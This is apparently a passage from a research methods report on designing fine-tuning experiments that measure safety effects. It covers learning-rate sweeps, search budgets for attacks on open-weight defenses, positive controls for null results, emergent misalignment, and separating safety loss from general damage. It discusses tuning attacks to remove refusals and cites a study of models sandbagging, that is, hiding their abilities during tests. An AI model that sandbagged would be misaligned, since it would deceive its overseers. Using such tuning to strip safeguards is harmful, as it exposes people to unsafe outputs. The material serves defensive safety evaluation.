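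Chance also affects which settings an adaptive search tries. The search runs more trials near a setting that looks unusually harmful because of its seed, and those trials soon correct the error. But if the seed makes a setting look unusually mild, the search may stop testing nearby, and nobody finds out that the score was too low.

The result of a search also depends on the score it maximizes. Hossain and colleagues had Optuna maximize harmfulness alone and applied their capability bound afterwards, so Optuna could run trials on settings that the bound would later exclude. If the search had treated those runs as failures, it would probably have found somewhat more harmful settings within the bound.

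A group that needs both results should draw the curve first. An adaptive search can then start from the most damaging points on the curve, and the paper can report the two sets of runs separately.

### Choosing the options and the rates

The learning rate should usually come first, since extra steps can't always make up for a rate that is too low. The order after that is less clear. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PLoRA*, started from the best LoRA settings they had found for Qwen-2.5-7B and varied one option at a time on four tasks. Accuracy changed by these amounts:

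| Option varied | Smallest change across tasks | Largest change across tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | 5.0% | 14.2% |
| Batch size | 3.2% | 11.3% |
| LoRA rank | 4.5% | 13.1% |
| LoRA α | 2.5% | 5.9% |

Batch size mattered more than learning rate on two of the tasks. But the search covered only a 20-fold range of learning rates, and accuracy may depend on different hyperparameters than refusals do.

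LoRA's α can usually stay at a fixed multiple of the rank. It acts much like the learning rate, so varying both partly tests the same thing twice. For robustness claims, it is better to vary the number of steps, the schedule and the warmup before α. Testing other optimizers seems less urgent. When Hossain and colleagues let a 70-trial search use two alternatives to the AdamW optimizer, the strongest attacks still used AdamW and were no more harmful than before.

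Even spacing on a log scale means that each learning rate is the same multiple of the one before. For k rates from a to b, that multiple is

(b/a)^(1/(k − 1))

Six rates spaced evenly on a log scale from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻³ are a factor of about 3.1 apart. Rounded, they are 1 × 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵, 1 × 10⁻⁴, 3 × 10⁻⁴, 1 × 10⁻³ and 3 × 10⁻³. Even spacing on a linear scale would put the second rate at about 6 × 10⁻⁴. In the invented example from the first section, dataset A had removed most refusals by 3 × 10⁻⁴, so the whole transition would fall between the first two points.

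This range suits LoRA. For full fine-tuning, both ends should be about ten times lower, in line with the gap between Hugging Face's default learning rate and the one in its LoRA recipe.

### An allocation of 24 runs

Suppose that a group wants to know whether a dataset weakens refusals and at what training strength. It has a matched control dataset, with examples of the same number, length and format but without the content under suspicion. It could spend 24 runs as follows, with everything except the data, learning rate and seed held fixed:

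| Data | Learning rates | Seeds at each rate | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test | All six | 1 | 6 |
| Control | All six | 1 | 6 |
| Test | Two nearest the transition | 3 more | 6 |
| Control | The same two | 3 more | 6 |

The results of the first 12 runs determine which learning rates to use for the other 12. For dataset A, refusals fell from 63% at 10⁻⁴ to 24% at 3 × 10⁻⁴, so the extra seeds should be run at those two rates. The group should write down the rule for choosing the rates before it sees any results.

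The standard deviation between seeds is about 4 percentage points, according to an estimate earlier in this report. If that holds here, comparing four test runs with four control runs at one rate has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 10 points. At the other four rates, with only one run on each side, a gap of less than 11 points could easily be noise. Results may vary more between seeds near the transition, where a small difference in training can change the refusal rate a lot. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the four-run comparison would need a true difference of about 24 points for the same chance of detection.

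The design locates the threshold dose only roughly. A straight line on a log scale between 63% refusals at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and 24% at 3 × 10⁻⁴ crosses 50% at about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. If refusals collapse all at once, though, the threshold could be anywhere between those two learning rates. One run halfway between them would narrow that range, which more seeds at the same two learning rates would not do.

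Four seeds can also easily miss a failure that affects only one seed in five. Because every run has the same number of steps and the same schedule, the design can't show whether longer training would change the curve. The design supports a claim about a dataset's effect over a range of learning rates, but not a claim that a defense is robust.

Using all 24 runs on the test data would put neighboring rates only a factor of 1.3 apart. The curve would be much finer, but the group could not tell how much of it was due to the content of the data. If the first 12 runs show no transition, the remaining runs should extend the range or the number of steps instead of adding seeds at the rates already tested.

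### The expected best result after n trials

More trials generally find a more extreme result, so a best score means little without the number of trials behind it. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best score as a function of that number. Suppose a group has run B random trials and sorted the scores from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_B. The estimate for n trials is

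expected best = Σ vᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

The term (i/B)ⁿ is the chance that n random draws from these scores are all vᵢ or lower. Subtracting the next term gives the chance that vᵢ is the highest score drawn.

Five random attacks on a model might have StrongREJECT scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. If two trials are drawn from these with replacement, the chances that each score is the best are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25. Weighting the scores by these chances gives an expected best score of 0.52.

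The formula runs low because it can draw the same trial twice. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved this and gave an unbiased alternative, which averages the best score over every possible set of n different trials:

| Trials | Original formula | Unbiased formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

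In a robustness test, the highest score is the worst case, so underestimating it makes a defense look stronger than it is. The error can also reverse a ranking. In a simulation with 25 trials, Tang and colleagues found that the original formula, on average, ranked the worse of two text classifiers higher for budgets of 20 trials or more. They also found that 95% confidence intervals computed by resampling the observed scores, a common method, contained the true value only about 70% of the time at 20 trials. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides confidence bands that avoid this problem.

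Both formulas assume independent random trials, so they do not apply to a grid or to Optuna, which chooses each trial based on earlier ones. To estimate the expected result of an adaptive search like Optuna's, a group would have to repeat the whole search.

### Equal search budgets

Suppose that two defenses are equally weak, and that random attacks on either produce the five scores above equally often. A group that tries one attack on the first defense and three on the second should expect worst scores of about 0.38 and 0.60. The second defense looks much worse only because the group searched harder. (The original formula is exact here, since the five scores are now the true distribution.)

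A comparison can still be valid when the budgets are unequal. If a defense has the lower worst-case score after 40 trials and its rival had only five, more trials on the rival could only widen the gap. But if the defense with 40 trials has the higher score, either the defense or the larger budget could be the reason. Dodge and colleagues make the equivalent argument about model performance. They also found rankings that changed with the budget. With fewer than ten trials, logistic regression, a simple classifier, had better expected accuracy than a neural network, but the neural network did better with larger budgets.

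Readers often can't check whether budgets were equal. Of 50 language-processing papers from 2018 that Dodge and colleagues examined, 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the range searched. More recently, Lee and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate. Even with equal numbers of trials, a comparison can favor one method if its search range is better chosen, so a paper should report both the range and the number of trials.

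In tests of defenses, the attack and the defense often receive unequal tuning. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defenses to three models, mostly at the settings in the original papers, and then tuned the attacks on each defended model. Most of the defenses failed, but the original settings had not always suited the new models. One defense had little effect until the researchers raised its learning rate 40-fold, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Another caused severe forgetting at the original 50 epochs, so they used five.

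These results support the claim that defenses fail at roughly their published settings. They are weaker evidence that the methods can't work, which is why the separate experiment with tuned versions of two defenses was useful. Tuning reduced the damage the defenses themselves did to general ability in five of six cases. However, the experiment tuned them only against the weak attack, so it is unknown whether tuning against the full-strength attack would have helped.

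In a fair test, every defense gets the same tuning budget, and the attacker then runs a fresh search on each finished model. The attacker should go last because the defender of an open-weight model can't respond after release.

### Cheaper pilots and when they mislead

Training LoRA adapters in parallel on one GPU saves time with little scientific risk. A single LoRA run leaves much of a GPU idle, so Yan and colleagues trained many adapters at once on a shared copy of the frozen model. Each adapter went through the same calculations as in a separate run, but the whole set finished up to 7.5 times sooner. This method would suit the 24 runs above well.

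Stopping weak runs early is riskier. *ALTO* (Zuo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) stops runs that diverge or overfit, and after 5% of the planned steps it keeps only the quarter with the lowest loss on held-out examples. In the paper's tests, the eventual best run was always in that quarter. This is a good way to find one useful model, but it would remove both ends of a response curve, because runs at the lowest rates learn too slowly and runs at the highest rates diverge. It could also discard the most harmful run, which may not have a low loss.

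Training on less data is another option. Baek and colleagues found that task performance after training on a random 10% of the data correlated with performance after training on all of it, at 0.87 for mathematics and 0.94 for code. With 1% of the data, the correlations fell to 0.70 and 0.74. These figures concern how well settings rank by task performance, so they don't show that refusals would break down at the same learning rate. A pilot with a tenth of the steps is also a much weaker dose, so by the product rule, a transition at 10⁻⁴ in a 1,000-step run would move to 10⁻³ in a 100-step pilot.

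Studies of pretraining also show that the best learning rate depends on the length of the run. *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues, 2024) found that longer training needs a significantly lower rate, though *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) found that the best rate declined only slightly in runs of up to 100 billion tokens. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) compared 4,842 schedules on a small model and found that the best schedule for a short run was never the start of the best schedule for a long run.

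A pilot on a smaller model from the same family can suggest a range, though transferring a learning rate between model sizes can be unreliable. Transferring between families is worse. In experiments by Baek and colleagues, LLaMA2-7B scored 32.7% on grade-school mathematics with settings found for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 62.9% using its own settings. The pilot should also use the real dataset. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, mathematics accuracy fell by 7.4% with settings tuned for a language-understanding task.

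Short pilot runs are most useful for finding the top of the learning-rate range. A constant rate that breaks the model within 100 steps will probably leave it broken after 1,000, so the full sweep needs at most one rate above it. The full sweep should still include rates that have no effect in 100 steps, because they may have a large effect in 1,000.

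## When does a null result mean that fine-tuning had no safety effect?

At the low end of a sweep, the safety score stays flat because the training is too weak to change the model. A paper that tests only one setting can get the same flat score and conclude that its data are harmless. Weak training is one of several explanations to rule out first:

| What a flat score can mean | What rules it out |
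| --- | --- |
| Too little training | The model does better on new examples of the trained task and behaves differently on prompts like the training data |
| A bug in training or testing | A dataset known to cause the effect does so in the same pipeline |
| An insensitive test | The same test detects the behavior in another model |
| Opposing effects that cancel | Separate results for each behavior and question are also flat |

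If all of these checks pass, either the fine-tuning had no safety effect or the effect was too small for the experiment to measure. Most of the checks are positive controls, which are measurements that must change if the fine-tuning took effect and the test works.

### Did the model learn what it was trained on?

If a model trained on insecure code still writes secure code for new requests, its good behavior elsewhere can't show how learning to write insecure code affects a model. The most basic control is therefore to test the model on held-out examples of the trained task, which were not in the training set. A second control measures the behavior that the data should change, on prompts like those in the training set.

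Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the second control in *Safety Offset Learning* before testing for a safety effect. They reworded harmless instructions so that a model tended to refuse them, then trained it to give the original harmless answers to see whether it would also answer harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 34.2% to 1.9%, so the training had worked. Its answers to a separate set of harmful requests then averaged 2.82 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary instructions.

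If that score had stayed near 1, the drop in refusals would have made the null result meaningful, because the model would have learned to answer harmless prompts without becoming more willing to answer harmful ones. The main weakness is that Wang and colleagues used one seed per condition in the experiments where they state the number of seeds, and their main results have no error bars.

Another of Wang and colleagues' datasets, which paired ordinary instructions with answers from a less cautious model, had no such control. A smaller Llama model answered 5% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase after training on it, compared with 4% after training on ordinary data. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model learned little from this dataset or learned something that did not carry over to harmful requests.

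A null result in a larger study fails its positive control. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets meant to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight behaviors, such as deception and hallucination, and expressed each change as a share of the largest possible increase. The average change was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B but 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

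Two of the datasets directly trained models to hallucinate or to flatter users. For these datasets, Domingues and colleagues left the trained behavior out of the average and reported it separately as a control. Hallucination training raised hallucination by 0.48 to 0.995 in six of the models. In Qwen3.8-27B, neither behavior changed at all after the model was trained on it. The control is rough, with only 23 and 71 questions, all on subjects absent from the training data. But if a model has not learned the trained behavior, it can't be used to test whether that behavior spreads.

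Domingues and colleagues think a training problem is unlikely, because the LoRA weights converged and were active during testing. They suggest that LoRA may have less effect on this model's unusual architecture, where it reached the attention weights in only 16 of 64 layers. If so, the training was still too weak for this model. Every run used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a twentieth of the rate in Hugging Face's LoRA recipe, although a larger LoRA scaling factor partly made up for this. Runs at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ would help show whether the model resists emergent misalignment or would develop it with stronger training.

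However, a failed control does not invalidate a positive result. Gemma-4-31B also barely changed on the two trained behaviors, but its deception score rose by 0.425.

### Why falling training loss is weak evidence

Training loss is a poor positive control because it is an average over all the tokens in the answers, and a model can lower it without learning the behavior in question. Suppose that every answer in a dataset has 200 tokens and opens with the same 20-token phrase. If the original model has a loss of 3 on the phrase and 0.8 on the rest, its average loss is 1.02. If it then learns the phrase perfectly and nothing else, the average falls to 0.72, a 29% drop that could be mistaken for successful training. A model can also memorize a small dataset, which lowers the training loss without improving its answers to new prompts.

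In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer all of their reworded prompts with one fixed refusal sentence, expecting its safeguards to stay intact. The loss fell to 0.019 in the first epoch and then to zero. The trained model gave the same sentence in reply to all 520 harmful requests and all 200 harmless ones. The harmful requests alone would have suggested a clean null result, because the model answered 0% of them, compared with 1% before training. Wang and colleagues discovered the problem because they had also tested harmless requests, and they reported the experiment as unresolved.

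### Using the control to set the learning rate

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used a positive control to choose a learning rate for each model. They were looking for models that hid their abilities during tests. In one method, they trained each model on a single correct answer and checked whether its test scores rose. If a model failed to learn that answer, its scores might stay flat whether or not it was hiding its abilities.

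They therefore tuned the learning rates by hand so that each model reached 100% accuracy on the trained question around the middle of 64 epochs. The resulting rates ranged from 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.8 × 10⁻⁴, a fourfold difference. This timing also meant that the saved checkpoints came from both before and after each model mastered the question.

This method is fair if the researchers look only at the trained question while choosing the learning rate. If they also look at the outcome they are studying, they can stop at whichever rate gives the result they prefer.

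### Can the pipeline and the test detect an effect?

Wang and colleagues also used the same procedure to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on openly harmful examples, and the model scored 4.64 out of 5 for harmfulness. A low score after training on another dataset is therefore unlikely to come from broken training software or a judge that never gives high scores. This control would not detect a fault in that other dataset, such as blank answers, but held-out performance would.

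The dataset used as a control has to be one that causes misalignment in the model under test. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein found that fine-tuning on insecure code consistently caused misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly at the largest sizes, so it may be a poor control for a small model.

Some studies discard runs that fail the control. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines how further training changes models that are already misaligned, and it excludes runs in which the first stage of training did not produce misalignment. That rule suits its question, but in a study of whether a dataset causes misalignment, it would discard the null results.

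A test that detects a large effect may miss a small one, so it helps to try the test on a weakly affected model too. One way to make such a model is to dilute a dataset that works. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the smaller Llama model answered 11% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase when 10% of the training examples were reworded, compared with 94% with undiluted data and 4% with ordinary data.

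A test that detects a behavior in one model can miss it in another. *Conditional misalignment* tested GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code, using the eight questions that had exposed emergent misalignment in the original insecure-code study. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings.

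The same paper overturned an earlier null result. The original study found no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code that users requested for educational purposes, but GPT-4.1 trained on that data became misaligned on prompts that mentioned an educational purpose. A null result is therefore much more convincing if some of the test prompts resemble the training data.

Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. When Domingues and colleagues trained their models on control datasets with good answers, deception fell by 0.114 and hallucination rose by 0.029, but the average over all behaviors fell by only 0.023. Similarly, if a model starts answering 10 of 100 harmful requests and stops answering 10 others, its refusal rate stays the same. Comparing the answers request by request would reveal the change. Some answers change at random, so researchers should first count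 how many differ between two samples from the original model.

### How small an effect can the experiment rule out?

A statistically nonsignificant result does not show that fine-tuning had no effect, because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a large one. Equivalence testing requires evidence for the claim of no effect. Researchers state in advance the smallest effect that would matter, called the margin, and can claim that there is no meaningful effect only if the confidence interval excludes effects of that size or larger.

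Suppose that a fine-tuned model gives 100 answers and none are misaligned. If the true misalignment rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. For a rate of 3%, that is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could therefore still be about 3%. More generally, n answers without a misaligned one rule out rates above roughly 3/n:

| Answers, none misaligned | Highest rate not ruled out |
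| --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

With a margin of 1%, a null claim needs about 300 answers with none misaligned, or about 470 with one misaligned, so zero out of 100 is not enough. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports a pilot test in which a model fine-tuned on harmless medical data gave no misaligned answers out of 112, which means the true rate could still be as high as 2.6%. The paper also cautions that this is not a matched comparison, because the pilot used different prompts from the main experiment.

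These limits apply only to the one trained model and the kind of questions in the test. The same formula gives much weaker limits when applied to training runs. If five runs with different seeds all produce aligned models, up to 45% of seeds could still produce misaligned ones.

When the rate is not close to zero, the interval should be for the difference from a control. Suppose the margin is a 5-point drop in refusals, and four runs on the test data refuse 1 point less often, on average, than four control runs. If the standard deviation between seeds is 4 points, the 90% confidence interval for the drop (the standard interval for an equivalence test at the 5% level, with 5% in each tail) runs from −4.5 to 6.5 points. The interval includes 5, so the null claim fails even though the measured difference is small. With eight runs per group and the same 1-point difference, the interval would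 be −2.5 to 4.5, and the claim would succeed. That takes 16 runs at a single learning rate, two-thirds of the 24-run budget discussed earlier.

Equivalence testing can't replace positive controls. For Qwen3.8-27B, the 95% interval for the average change was 0.000 to 0.002, which would fall within almost any equivalence margin. But Domingues and colleagues computed it by resampling test questions for models trained with one seed, so it doesn't account for variation between seeds or show whether the training was strong enough.

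### "Any control will pass if the training is hard enough"

This standard may seem to make null results impossible. Whenever a control shows no safety effect, a critic can ask for a higher learning rate, and hard enough training will eventually damage the model's safeguards whatever the data contain.

But training longer or at a higher learning rate does not always make a control pass. The model that answered everything with one sentence already had a training loss of zero, so more training on the same data would not have improved its answers to new prompts. At very high learning rates, a model may not learn the task at all.

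Where harder training does help, researchers should keep it from deciding the outcome by setting a passing score in advance, based on the trained task rather than the safety result. They should also limit how much capability the model can lose, as TamperBench did. If no setting meets both conditions, the experiment is inconclusive, because the model could not learn the data without too much general damage. The harmless-data control shows how much of any safety change comes from the harder training itself.

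A null claim should cover every learning rate from the lowest that passes the control to the highest within the capability bound. Passing the control at one rate is not enough, since low-rate runs on Qwen3-235B left behaviors in place that higher rates removed. For example, a paper might claim that a dataset lowers refusals by less than 5 points at any learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. A critic could refute this by finding a larger drop within that range, but not by training at 10⁻² until the model breaks.

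## How can a safety effect be told from general damage to the model?

Hard training can damage a model's general abilities, and this damage can raise or lower its safety score. The model may stop refusing harmful requests when it stops following instructions. It may also look safe because it can no longer write useful text, including useful answers to harmful requests.

The one-letter answers that Llama Guard marked as unsafe came from damage to the model and were not harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a wider pattern when they used GPT-2, an older language model, to compute the perplexity of each answer, which is high when the text is hard to predict. Among their versions of Qwen-3-4B, checkpoints whose answers had higher perplexity tended to have higher harmfulness rates.

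*Beyond Average Safety* (2026), which tests defenses against harmful examples mixed into fine-tuning data, contains an example of the opposite error. On grade-school mathematics, SafeLoRA and a related method called AsFT gave the least harmful models, but only because those models failed to learn the task, with an accuracy of about 15%. Skipping the fine-tuning would also give low harmfulness and low accuracy.

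### Plotting safety against capability loss

Plotting capability loss on the horizontal axis and the safety measure on the vertical axis can help separate a safety effect from general damage. Each point is one setting, and a line starts at the original model and joins the points in order of training strength. Because the learning rate is on neither axis, the plot can compare methods that need different rates.

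In an invented example, a group fine-tunes a model on harmless data. The model refuses 95% of harmful requests before training. The group compares ordinary fine-tuning with methods M and N, which are both meant to preserve refusals. Each cell gives the capability loss in percentage points and then the refusal rate:

| Learning rate | Ordinary | Method M | Method N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2, 85% | 0, 94% | 2, 92% |
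| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 6, 60% | 2, 85% | 6, 80% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 12, 30% | 6, 60% | 12, 65% |
| 1 × 10⁻³ | 25, 10% | 12, 30% | 25, 40% |

From a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ upward, M gives the same result as ordinary training at the next lower rate, so its points lie on the same path. M looks like the best method at 10⁻⁴ only because it makes the training about three times weaker, which lowering the learning rate would also do. N follows a different path. After losing 6 points of capability, a model trained with N still refuses 80% of harmful requests, compared with 60% for ordinary training.

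M could still be worth using if it taught the model more of the intended task for the same capability loss, so the group should also report accuracy on the trained task.

A StrongREJECT score may rise as refusals disappear and then fall as the answers turn to nonsense. A score of 0.3 could therefore come from a slightly changed model or a broken one. Connecting the points in order shows which it is.

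### Choosing a summary and a bound

The simplest summary compares safety at a matched capability loss, such as the 60% and 80% above. If no run has exactly that loss, researchers can estimate the value between two neighboring runs. Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, has another way to match models. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) mixes the weights from before and after unlearning:

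mixed weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × unlearned weights

Adjusting α for each method until all the models perform equally well on other material makes it fair to compare how much each method removed. But a mixed model may behave differently from one produced directly by training.

A report can also give the best safety score among runs within a capability bound. This suits a user who will accept a set loss in capability and wants the safest model. In the table above, a 5-point bound would select M at 3 × 10⁻⁵. For a claim about attacks, the report would instead give the most harmful run within the bound, as TamperBench does. When selecting the safest run, a minimum accuracy on the trained task is also needed to rule out runs that barely trained. For example, in the mathematics experiment by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint of Llama-3.1-8B reached 49.7%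 accuracy, compared with 45.9% before training and 68.5% with ordinary LoRA.

The choice of bound can reverse a ranking. In another invented example, attackers search for the most harmful run against defenses P and Q, with these worst StrongREJECT scores:

| Largest capability loss allowed | Defense P | Defense Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 5 points | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 10 points | 0.80 | 0.55 |

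P is better under the two tighter bounds and Q is better under the loosest. The choice of minimum accuracy can also change which method looks better. In the earlier results for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, SafeLoRA's safest checkpoint is slightly less harmful than the LoRA checkpoint, but a minimum accuracy of 68% would exclude that SafeLoRA checkpoint and make SafeLoRA look worse than LoRA. Without the minimum, SafeLoRA leads by only about six answers out of 1,840, so the reversal is weak evidence about SafeLoRA, but a paper that reported only one bound would have hidden the reversal.

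Researchers who report the full frontier don't have to choose a bound on capability loss. The frontier contains every run that no other run beats on both safety and capability. If one method's frontier is safer at every level of capability loss, its advantage doesn't depend on the bound. If the frontiers cross, researchers have to state which levels of loss matter for their claim. A frontier takes more runs than a single comparison, and the methods need equal search budgets.

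Comparisons between defenses should also measure capability loss from the original, undefended model. A bound that compares each attacked model with the same model before the attack leaves out damage from the defense itself. The TAR model that Hossain and colleagues tested had a worst-case StrongREJECT score 0.12 below that of the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But before any attack, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of the apparent protection could therefore be an inability to write specific, convincing answers.

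### SafeLoRA on four models

Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose that researchers choose settings by task accuracy. To support this, they trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets. For each combination of model and dataset, they tried two LoRA ranks and two choices of layers, and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, which gave 400 LoRA checkpoints. They tested these on 1,840 harmful prompts and measured the perplexity of the answers. They also measured accuracy for the four datasets with checkable answers.

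SafeLoRA uses the difference between a model's weights before and after its original safety and instruction training to define a set of safe directions. Where a LoRA update points too far from these directions, SafeLoRA replaces it with its projection onto them. These are some of the results for the most accurate checkpoint of each method, with accuracy followed by the harmfulness rate:

| Model and task | LoRA | SafeLoRA |
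| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3-4B, mathematics | 72.8%, 8.5% | 79.1%, 6.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, science | 55.4%, 10.8% | 47.4%, 8.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B, science | 77.7%, 5.7% | 75.9%, 9.7% |

The four models and four checkable datasets make 16 such comparisons. SafeLoRA was less harmful and at least as accurate in five, less harmful but less accurate in six, and worse on both measures in five. SafeLoRA had no consistent advantage, though some differences were tiny.

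The six mixed results are the hardest to interpret. SafeLoRA removes part of a finished update, so, like method M, it might only undo some of the training. To check, one could shrink the ordinary LoRA update until its accuracy matched SafeLoRA's, and then compare harmfulness. If SafeLoRA were still safer, some of its benefit would come from which parts of the update it removes.

Accuracy on the trained task doesn't measure general ability. When Qwen-3-4B largely lost the ability to answer in sentences, its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions rose from 78.2% to 86.9%. Perplexity can reveal that kind of damage, but a model that replies to everything with the same fluent sentence can still have low perplexity.

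### Does capability loss predict the change in safety?

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, found no tendency for models that lost more capability to show larger changes in safety. We would expect that tendency if general damage explained most safety effects. They translated 1,000 harmless English training examples into eight other languages and trained six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on each version. With repeated seeds, different run lengths and a few other settings, they tested 357 models. They measured safety by the share of *SORRY-Bench* requests that a model fulfilled, and capability with TinyMMLU, a short version of MMLU.

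Gemma-3-1B fulfilled 30.2% of the English requests before training, 65.5% after training in English and 76.8% after training in Hindi. Its TinyMMLU scores tended to rise with compliance, so general damage is a poor explanation for the increase in compliance. Llama-3.2-1B became more compliant as its scores fell, while most of the other models generally became less compliant as their scores rose or stayed level. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that safety changes are largely independent of general capability.

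A capability score shouldn't stand in for a safety test, but it is still necessary. Qwen3-0.6B fulfilled 83.2% of harmful requests before training and 36.5% after training in Hindi. This drop may not reflect an improvement in safety, because the fine-tuned versions also fulfilled fewer harmless requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the model was collapsing. TinyMMLU has only 100 questions, so it could miss a modest loss of ability.

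Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, tested the damage explanation more directly. They trained Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. Afterwards, a safety classifier flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2%. The quality of its answers to ordinary instructions fell from 6.32 to 5.89 on a 7-point scale. They then applied only a fraction of the finished weight change, without retraining. For one seed, the results were:

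| Share of the weight change | Loss of answer quality | Rise in flagged Korean answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.08 | 3.8 points |
| 50% | 0.24 | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 0.32 | 9.3 points |
| 100% | 0.38 | 14.1 points |

Harm and damage grew together, so we can't tell from this path whether one caused the other. The 25% model comes closest to separating them. Across three seeds, its flagged rate rose by 4.0 points with no statistically significant loss of quality. But the classifier also flagged slightly more answers to harmless requests, and after subtracting that increase, the rise was no longer significant.

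Nikkumbh and colleagues also made random weight changes as large as the real one. These moved the flagged rate by no more than 0.3 points, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the harm. But the random changes didn't lower answer quality, so this control doesn't test whether general damage to the model explains the harm. A more informative control would enlarge the random changes until quality fell by 0.38 and then count the flagged answers.

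In another test, training the model to summarize news in one sentence improved its overlap with human-written summaries by 8.2 ROUGE-L points, but flagged Korean answers still rose by 4.5 points. The safety effect can therefore appear in a model that got better at its task. But answer quality on ordinary instructions fell by 0.45, so general damage could still have contributed.

### How coherence filters change the sample

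Studies of emergent misalignment need a coherence filter because a judge model may give nonsense a low alignment score, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* explains. Without the filter, the misalignment rate would rise whenever fluency fell. But the filter usually removes more answers as training gets stronger, so the remaining answers are a different sample at each training strength.

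Suppose a test has two questions and a model answers each 100 times. On question 1, 20% of its answers are misaligned, and on question 2 none are. If every answer is coherent, the overall rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%. After harder training, the model answers question 1 with computer code 80 times, and a coherence filter removes those answers. If 20% of the remaining 20 are misaligned, the overall rate is 4 out of 120, or 3.3%. The overall rate falls by two-thirds even though the rate among coherent answers to question 1 hasn't changed. If the code had replaced answers to question 2 instead, the overall rate would have risen to 20 out of 120, or 16.7%.

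Something similar may have happened in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), an analysis by Chris Cundy of the research group FAR.AI. Cundy trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code at 18 LoRA ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. As the rank rose, the loss on new examples of insecure code fell steadily, but misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50 and then declined. This fits Cundy's hypothesis that a tightly constrained update changes the model's whole personality because it has little room to learn a specific skill.

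However, models with a lower loss also wrote more of their answers as code, and the judge usually rated those answers as less coherent. The filter therefore probably removed more answers at high ranks, which could explain some of the decline. Cundy notes this problem and adds that the misalignment rate was only about 2% and came mostly from two questions. Models with ranks above 192 were also compressed, which could have contributed to the decline.

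The filter's settings also vary between papers. *Conditional misalignment* uses a coherence cut-off of 99 instead of the usual 50 in one variant, and in some experiments it also discards answers that are mostly code. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) instead chooses learning rates that leave about 20% of answers excluded at the end of training. For two models trained on insecure code, this meant halving the usual learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵. Similar exclusion rates make the samples more comparable, but the models no longer receive the same dose. A 20% exclusion rate is also large compared with the 6% misalignment rate that the paper treats as dangerous.

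A paper can show the effect of its filter by plotting the shares of aligned, misaligned and incoherent answers separately. Gupta and colleagues give enough detail to do this for one model trained on harmless aesthetic preferences. Of its 1,200 answers, 918 were coherent and 54 of those were misaligned, which is 5.9% of coherent answers or 4.5% of all answers. The incoherent answers made up 23.5% of the total. Averaging the per-question rates would also fix the two-question example above, where the average stays at 10%, but it can't correct for the filter removing particular kinds of answer to the same question.

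### Which capability tests to use

One test is rarely enough because fine-tuning can damage some abilities and leave others intact. Domingues and colleagues use three tests that need no judge model: multiple-choice science questions, mathematics problems and IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer. They treat a rise in misalignment as potentially confounded if the average score on these tests falls by more than 5 points. Ministral-3-14B, whose misalignment rose the most, lost 6.7 points, so damage may account for some of its result. But Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points, and its misalignment rose less than half as much.

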